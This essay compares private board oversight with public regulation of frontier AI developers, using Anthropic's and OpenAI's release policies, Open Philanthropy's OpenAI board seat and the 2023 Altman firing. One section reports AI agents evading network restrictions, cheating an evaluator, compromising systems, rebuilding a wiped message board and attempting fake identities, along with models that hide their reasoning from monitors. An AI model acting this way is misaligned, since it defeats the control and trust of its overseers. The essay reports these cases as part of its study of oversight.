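# Private board seats or public governance: who should oversee frontier AI developers

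## What it means to govern a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Prominent examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both set out to be different from ordinary companies. Governing such a developer means deciding what it may train, use and release, and who has the last word when people disagree. Directors, trustees or the board of a nonprofit parent can exercise this power from inside the company, while regulators, courts, legislatures and, at least potentially, members of the public can exercise it from outside. Supporters of the two routes disagree largely about which can steer a developer, meaning change what it does on an important decision against its management's wishes.

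### Who can stop a release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many staff at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us".

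Suppose these employees are right about one model. Who can stop its release, and who is accountable if nobody does? *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the institutions around frontier AI, uses the word "stop" in a strict sense that excludes anyone who can only recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, staff experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy models. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. The board and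 the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers already create.

OpenAI also gives the go/no-go decision to its chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and may act without the group's participation. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and information. OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. OpenAI's directors therefore have an express veto that Anthropic's policy does not give its directors in the ordinary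 case, although Anthropic's directors keep a board's general powers over the chief executive.

Both documents give less attention to who is accountable for a bad decision. Each company promises corrective action if an employee reports a breach of the policy and an investigation confirms it, but that promise does not cover a decision that followed every step and still turned out badly. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not the substance of its decisions.

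A developer can restrain itself. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra and paused some other work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner welcomed the delay. But no director, trustee or official overruled anyone in Axios' account, and the federal review that both companies faced was voluntary. Management chose to wait, which is weaker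 evidence about oversight than a case in which management wanted to go ahead and could not.

Release is also only one of the decisions that matter. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models that it never intended to release, so it is not an example of a dangerous product held back. But an overseer with power only over releases would have no say in how the company trains or uses such a model.

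### Boards, duties and company forms

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves major decisions such as mergers, large financings and the sale of the business, but it does not run the company day to day. Most directors of a large company have other jobs, meet several times a year and rely on management for most of what they know about the company.

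Directors owe *fiduciary duties*, the legal obligations of someone who manages affairs on another's behalf. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its owners ahead of their own. Whose interests count matters a great deal for AI safety. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that the prevailing norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, is to maximize shareholders' wealth. Under that norm, profit should win if it conflicts with safety. In practice, a cautious board still has considerable room to delay a product, because under the "business judgment rule" courts seldom second-guess directors who decide in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. But the board has little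 incentive to delay, since investors are the ones who can replace it.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see two drawbacks. Without shares to sell, a nonprofit will struggle to raise the money that frontier training requires. Its board also usually chooses its own successors, and there are no shareholders to vote the directors out or sue them. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are the main outside check in the United States.

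Some developers have tried to raise money and keep their mission by placing a nonprofit parent above a for-profit company. Investors fund the subsidiary, but the parent's board, which they do not elect, keeps ultimate control. OpenAI's nonprofit board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within about a week. Foundations have owned commercial companies for longer in parts of Europe, especially Denmark. The studies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein review generally find that these companies perform as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on whether they also do more good or less harm, though it is fairly favourable. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI developers competing for capital and computing power.

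A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The form widens what directors may, and must, consider, but it does not by itself change who elects them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider it weak for that reason. They argue that it depends on statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, and that a management bent on profit could treat the public purpose as a pretext. They put more hope in arrangements that change who chooses the directors. Anthropic combines the PBC form with its trust, and OpenAI's business is now a PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. In both cases, the PBC form is probably less important than the trust or nonprofit.

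### Private, public and mixed arrangements

All of these devices are forms of *private oversight*, in which the overseers draw their power from a company's own charter, shares or contracts. *Public regulation* consists of binding rules and orders that governments and courts make and enforce, whether or not the company agrees. *Public participation* covers ways for ordinary people to shape a developer's decisions directly, for example through citizens' assemblies, consultations or elected directors. Participation need not include the power to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how Microsoft's AI division opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September 2026. A consultation of this kind leaves the final text to the company.

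Private oversight is limited because a board can restrain only its own company, however good the company's charter is. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy. It no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals do, because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. It concludes that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Public regulation can cover several companies at once, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention several difficulties: regulators who know less than the companies they supervise, regulatory capture (regulators coming to serve the industry they supervise), research that moves abroad, and governments that want the technology for military purposes.

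Real arrangements mix these elements, as when public rules give private directors oversight duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on frontier AI transparency and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks. Material changes go both to them and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

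McDonnell and Rozenshtein would go further, suggesting that governments could regulate well-governed developers more lightly, or allow only companies with an approved structure to build advanced AI. Governments could also appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority, which would give officials information and a voice without full control. But they also warn that unusual company structures may lull regulators into overseeing less than they should. A mix of private and public oversight can therefore be weaker than it looks if company boards and regulators each rely on the other to act.

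### Steering the company and steering the AI

"Losing control" of frontier AI can mean that the overseers cannot steer the company, or that the company cannot steer its AI system. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these as failures of institutional and technical control, respectively. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, while institutional control means that identifiable people are in a position to decide that this should be done.

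Events in 2026 gave reasons to worry about the technical side. Between May and July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

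Rosenbacke and colleagues treat technical control as necessary but not sufficient for institutional control, and their proposals assume that the engineering works. A board's order to halt would fail if engineers could not carry it out, and even a company with excellent technical control could have a board that never uses it.

The two problems also make each other worse, because directors and regulators learn about a model mostly through the company's own tests. Mills' sources described advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give monitors a deceptive cover story. The risks Anthropic plans for include AI systems that have the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to assess their safety. If a system did so, even an overseer with every formal power could approve a release based on a misleading report.

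### Five tests of an overseer

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as an effective capacity that rests with people and institutions anyone can name. Its holders can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. Those who hold the capacity must also be accountable for failing to use it. Where a decision is irreversible, control exists only if someone can act before the point of no return. From this definition they derive three questions for anyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems:

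1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object to it?
3. What follows once AI systems produce new AI more quickly than people can review the results?

They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They also accept an honest statement that nobody has yet used or tested a stop. The number of stops is a poor measure of oversight, since many stops may mean either vigilant supervision or poor work earlier in the process. They learn more from how many decisions changed after a challenge.

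Their analysis yields five tests that apply equally to a director, a trustee, an outside evaluator and a government agency. The overseer needs *information* in a form that reveals the problem. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, so a board that depended on those engineers could hardly have understood it sooner.

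*Authority* means the power to stop or change a decision. OpenAI's board formally has this power, while its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

*Independence* depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseer. The advisory group also does poorly on this criterion, since its members are appointed by the executive whose decisions they review. Public bodies can lack independence too. In an example from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the regulator left the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and 346 people died in two crashes.

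The test of *time* is whether the overseer can understand a problem before the next step makes intervention pointless. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about "review debt", which accumulates when a company trains or deploys a new model before anyone has worked through the important uncertainties about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be quicker than building.

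*Accountability* means having to explain oneself and facing possible correction or sanction if the explanation is poor. In this view, decisions should be judged by their quality rather than their outcome, because people who fear blame for any bad result tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Overseers should also be held to account for doing nothing. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but it never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

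These five tests rest more on analogy than on evidence about AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues drew them from bank supervision, aviation, medicine and similar fields, and they acknowledge that the governance theory they cite does not establish that their proposals would work. Three of them also disclose that they work on tools for this sort of decision review. The tests are still hard to dispute as minimum requirements, because an overseer who failed any one of them could fail at the job in an obvious way. They are less useful for judging whether an overseer would decide well, or has any right to decide on the public's behalf. A board could pass all five and still block a model whose benefits far outweighed its risks.

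## How a board seat gives influence, and how much

One director can rarely stop a release, because boards decide by majority. A seat still gives its holder a vote, access to confidential information and regular contact with the people who run the company. The best-known attempt to use a single seat for AI safety began in 2017, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether the seat was worth having.

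### What one director can do

The value of a vote depends on how the other directors vote. OpenAI's board, for example, reached nine members in May 2021, when OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment of Will Hurd, a former congressman. If all nine members of a board of that size vote and a simple majority decides, one director's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. If each of those eight votes for or against a proposal independently and at even odds, 70 of the 256 equally likely combinations are even splits, so the ninth vote decides about 27% of the time.

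Real directors do not vote at random, and allies tend to vote together. If three of the other eight directors always vote as a bloc and the rest vote independently, the ninth director's chance of deciding falls to about 16%. With a bloc of four, it is about 6%. If five vote as a bloc, they are a majority and the ninth vote never decides. Anyone who wants control therefore needs several seats. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company that he had initially sought four of its seven board seats but expected his control to shrink as OpenAI gained shareholders, PBS reported.

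Voting rules can also make a single vote count for more. When OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit company under its nonprofit, it allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the new company. Those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board had eight members, so the rule could exclude at most three from such a vote. Under the same coin-toss assumption, each of the remaining five would cast the deciding vote 37.5% of the time.

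Directors can see far more than the public can, including budgets, safety tests and plans for unreleased models. But a right to information is of little use to a director who relies on management and does not know what to ask for. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified at the same trial about a pattern of behaviour by Sam Altman, the chief executive, related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Toner had helped dismiss Altman, so she was not a neutral witness, but her complaint shows how a director can have a vote and still lack the facts needed to use it.

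A director can also ask questions, request a report or press for an item on the agenda without a majority. Managers who expect a question about a risk have a reason to examine that risk beforehand. Even a non-voting observer can have this kind of influence. Paul Christiano may have it as an observer on the board of OpenAI's business, a role the OpenAI Foundation announced in 2026.

Votes on the chief executive and on new directors probably matter more than most others. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned for the board to elect outside directors by majority vote. An early director can therefore help choose colleagues who stay after that director leaves, but a later majority can use the same power to change the board's character. Only Adam D'Angelo remains from the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy.

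Directors exert much of their influence in conversations outside board meetings, where they can pass information out of a company as well as give it advice. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who advised OpenAI from 2016 and later joined its board, often acted as a go-between for Musk and the other founders. Before she became a director, she asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly to keep information flowing", according to Local News Matters (2026). When a lawyer asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job as a director, she answered "Certainly not", California Insider (2026) reported. Because directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company, an organisation that helps to place someone on a board cannot properly expect private reports in return.

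### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy was set up to help Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) described a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings, far more contact than most outside directors have.

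Open Philanthropy thought that money for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but it based the case for the grant on the partnership. It expected the few companies and nonprofits at the frontier to have great influence if "transformative AI" arrived, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It judged that OpenAI and Google's DeepMind best fitted this description. It expected a close relationship with one of them to teach it about the field, help make safety research respectable among leading AI researchers, and leave it better placed to respond to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead. It was willing to spend a lot on a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

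OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. OpenAI's public position had since moved closer to that view, but Open Philanthropy expected further disagreements and saw them as a reason for the partnership. Karnofsky planned to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

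Open Philanthropy had an obvious conflict of interest. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this on the grant page, which allowed readers to treat its judgement of OpenAI with more caution but could not make that judgement independent. It also expected existing informal relationships to make communication easier, so the ties that gave Karnofsky good access also made him a less independent overseer.

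Karnofsky's formal power was small at first. After Musk left the board in February 2018, the remaining directors were Karnofsky and three of the founders, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI, 2018). The three founders could outvote him if they agreed. By March 2019, five of the eight directors were not employees, which improved his odds of finding allies, although outside directors do not necessarily vote together.

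Karnofsky stayed beyond the grant's three-year term and left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. That September, OpenAI appointed Toner (OpenAI, 2021), who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Some observers saw her as Karnofsky's replacement, but OpenAI did not present her as a representative of Open Philanthropy, and it is unclear whether Karnofsky recommended her.

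There is little public evidence about what the seat changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". By one sympathetic account, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a secondhand report, the seat led to improvements that insiders cannot describe because of confidentiality agreements. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and had brought benefits, but he gave no example of a decision that the seat had changed. He also rejected the view that OpenAI had been a net harm to the world.

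The lack of a documented success is only weak evidence of failure, because board meetings are private and a director who persuades colleagues before a vote leaves little trace. OpenAI adopted its voting rule for directors with financial stakes while Karnofsky was one of eight people on the board, and his part in it is unknown. The seat's largest effect may have come after he left. Toner was one of the four directors named in OpenAI's November 2023 announcement of Altman's removal. The removal counts as an effect of the grant only if Karnofsky's seat made her appointment more likely.

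### Whether Open Philanthropy bought the seat

Soon after the grant, some people remarked that Open Philanthropy had got its seat cheaply, since $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have eventually. Ben Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety-minded project. Hoffman considered that endorsement the main thing Open Philanthropy gave in return for the seat, and thought it was a lot to give.

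People who replied to Hoffman offered other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a seat without a donation, and asked for one only so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Or the money might have mattered, because donors' pledges of about $1 billion were not cash in the bank. OpenAI's spending supports the second explanation. It spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

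Hoffman answered that a grant large enough to matter would be worse, because it would expand an organisation whose work he believed increased the risk from AI. On his argument, Open Philanthropy either helped OpenAI to grow or lent it a good reputation. Whether the grant helped OpenAI to grow depends on what OpenAI would have done without it, which nobody can know for certain. Defenders think OpenAI would have raised money from other sources sooner, and perhaps created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant did little to speed up AI and may have slightly delayed OpenAI's shift to commercial work. Critics reply that research is unpredictable, and that extra money at an early stage pays for more attempts at a breakthrough.

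From what is known, the negotiation had elements of both a purchase and an invitation. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant. Karnofsky later told Patel that getting a seat for a few years was "part of that grant". Defenders point out that young organisations commonly give seats to major backers, and they remember Altman's attitude as closer to an invitation than a sale. It is reasonable to say informally that Open Philanthropy bought the seat, since it came with the money, but the published terms included no shares and no permanent right to name a director. Without such a right, Open Philanthropy could not choose Karnofsky's successor itself and had to rely on goodwill.

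### Are seats worth seeking?

The case for board seats is mostly practical. A funder and a company can agree on a seat privately, without waiting for a legislature to pass a law or a regulator to hire experts. The director may learn about a dangerous system while it is still secret, and can raise objections before the company has committed itself. Open Philanthropy got these advantages for a sum small compared with what frontier AI now costs, but the low price depended on arriving early. By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years, and a charity offering $30 million would have had much less to bargain with.

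Critics counter that seats lend companies legitimacy. Hoffman was less worried about experts in 2017 than about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as an endorsement. If Open Philanthropy also funded the other AI safety groups and did not speak out about OpenAI's problems, they might mistake its silence for agreement across the field. Later critics added that the relationship had encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs at OpenAI, including jobs making its systems more capable.

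One reply is that OpenAI did not need the help, since it already had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Another is that the grant seemed to improve hardly anyone's opinion of OpenAI's safety work. These replies are less convincing about later recruits, whom Hoffman had in mind, although nobody has measured how many the grant influenced. Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI's standing to lend legitimacy to safety research. It would be surprising if the association had improved only one side's reputation.

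A seat can also quiet critics directly. A director must keep the company's secrets and usually argues with management in private, and a funder that wants to keep its access has a reason to do the same. How much this matters depends on whether the company would have ignored public criticism or changed more in response to it than it did in response to private advice. A funder with a seat could reduce the problem by also supporting independent critics and leaving them free to attack the company.

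A broader objection is that outsiders may see board seats as a bid for power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but was giving his own views, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He did not mean that its members were selfish, or even that their strategies were wrong. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence inside companies and favouring people concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants. Outsiders cannot easily verify motives, so they often judge such moves by who gains power, and they push back even when the stated reasons are good. Ngo expected power struggles to become harder to win as AI grew more important and attracted people who were extremely good at them.

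Karnofsky's board seat closely fits Ngo's description, although Ngo did not single out board seats. A single grantmaker with personal ties to OpenAI's staff obtained a say over technology that could affect everyone. A defender can reply that one vote among four, eight or nine is very limited power, and that it can make a company's leadership less dominant. The objection is stronger against a bloc of directors from the same movement. But even one seat can look like part of a larger plan when the same funder supports much of the field.

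Applied to boards, Ngo's remedies would favour an open appointment process and directors with broad experience over a private agreement between a funder and a developer. He recommended work with more public legitimacy, such as informing people and building safeguards against concentrated power. He also thought decision-makers' competence and ability to respond sensibly under stress mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI risk. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* doubted that more cooperative behaviour could prevent much of the backlash in the United States, where almost any prominent issue becomes polarised. If that is right, giving up seats would earn the safety community less goodwill than Ngo hoped, though the community would still avoid the accusation that it chose the overseers itself.

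## What happened when boards overrode investors

A majority of directors can act against the wishes of a company's investors, which one director cannot do alone, and two boards have done so in recent years. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In 2021 the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's moved to end its sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967, against the wishes of its owner, the consumer goods company Unilever. Both boards lost, and Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the two cases have the same underlying flaw. They study *mission guardians*, directors or trustees with the power to put a company's social mission ahead of its investors' profit.

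### What OpenAI's board could do, and what it knew

On paper, OpenAI's board was about as powerful as a board can be. The nonprofit's directors elected their own successors and fully controlled the for-profit company that ran the business. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, their only obligation in managing it was to carry out the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks) that benefits everyone. Each investor received a notice suggesting that they view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission took precedence over profit. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the for-profit company, but had no board seat.

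The directors had considerable authority but much less information. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that they learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release that happened without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was hardly a neutral witness, since Elon Musk had brought the case and she now works for one of his companies and has four children with him. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman could always make such episodes sound innocuous.

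The board also lacked the votes to remove Altman at first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered proposing it for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, part of which appears in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. Sutskever and three outsiders, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, then held four of the six seats, and Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, held the other two.

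After discussions with Sutskever, one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the three outside directors, using a disappearing email because he worried about a leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

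Most or all of the screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the memo, Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, without checking it with that person. He also alleged that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review, but he did not ask the colleague. Two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He testified that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The allegation about the review was one of the most relevant to safety, and the board could have tested it with a few conversations.

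A dispute about Toner's seat overlapped with these discussions. In October 2023 she published a co-written paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Toner said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and he testified that he had at one point supported her removal. Toner and Sutskever, who had recently been on opposite sides of this dispute, were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman.

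### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, November 17, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were firing him and removing him from the board. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned the same day. The board made Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did.

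OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, and putting it even more bluntly. Her reply had some logic, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe has no duty to keep a particular business alive, as the notice to investors had implied. But she was speaking to people whose careers, and in many cases shares, depended on that business. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but did not think OpenAI was in them.

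Over the same weekend, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputed this in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, saying that she had not brought about the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' views. Both agree that the call took place. Sutskever said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

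By Sunday, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were campaigning for Altman's return, and Microsoft was privately pressing for it. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the "only path" to defending the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

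That offer let employees threaten to leave for Microsoft together. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would do so unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed, though Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. At the 2026 trial he said he had signed to try to save the company, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. The board still had every legal power it had held on Friday, but it could not compel the staff to stay, and they were most of what made OpenAI valuable.

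On November 22 the board announced Altman's return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

Some of the people most concerned about safety later left OpenAI as well. Sutskever resigned in 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Murati also founded a rival. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness Team, testified that OpenAI dissolved both that team and its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

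### What witnesses said, and what anyone found

Two bodies have since formally examined these events, and neither settled whether Altman deceived his board. The first was the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board's special committee hired in December 2023. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but on a shortened timetable and without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

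The Japan Times (2024) reported that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. This clearance is narrow, because conduct that does not require dismissal may still justify it. The review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that the old board had acted in good faith but had not anticipated some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The committee that hired WilmerHale for the review belonged to a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of its members, but outsiders have not seen the report and cannot check it.

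The second examination came in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk claimed that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Altman's dismissal was background to that claim, but the trial produced the fullest public evidence about the crisis.

Toner's account of Altman's resistance to oversight covered more than the launch of ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she said the board had also acted on complaints from two members of his inner management team and on "his manipulation of board processes". McCauley said in a video deposition that OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. She described reports of other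 people copying his dishonesty, and "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour.

Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully, and feared that the company would fall apart. Her evidence on his candour is therefore more persuasive than that of the directors, who had their own decision to defend. But it does not independently support Sutskever's memo, because she had supplied most of the memo's material.

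Altman denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The lawyer said that people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information, or who releases a model without a required safety review. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, so his opinion was not evidence that Altman had done either.

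The jury never reached these questions. On May 18, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued after a three-year time limit had run out, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's conclusion. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

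The verdict therefore neither vindicated nor condemned Altman's dealings with the board. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati disagreed about whether Altman should go, but in sworn testimony all four described a chief executive whose word they could not rely on.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give nine of the subsidiary's eleven board seats to independent directors who chose their own colleagues and successors. These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they shared power with an owner, Unilever, which controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

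The board and Unilever kept their conflicts private for about two decades. The board says it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The chief executive wanted to close the factory, the directors objected that closing it would go against the social mission, and Unilever gave way.

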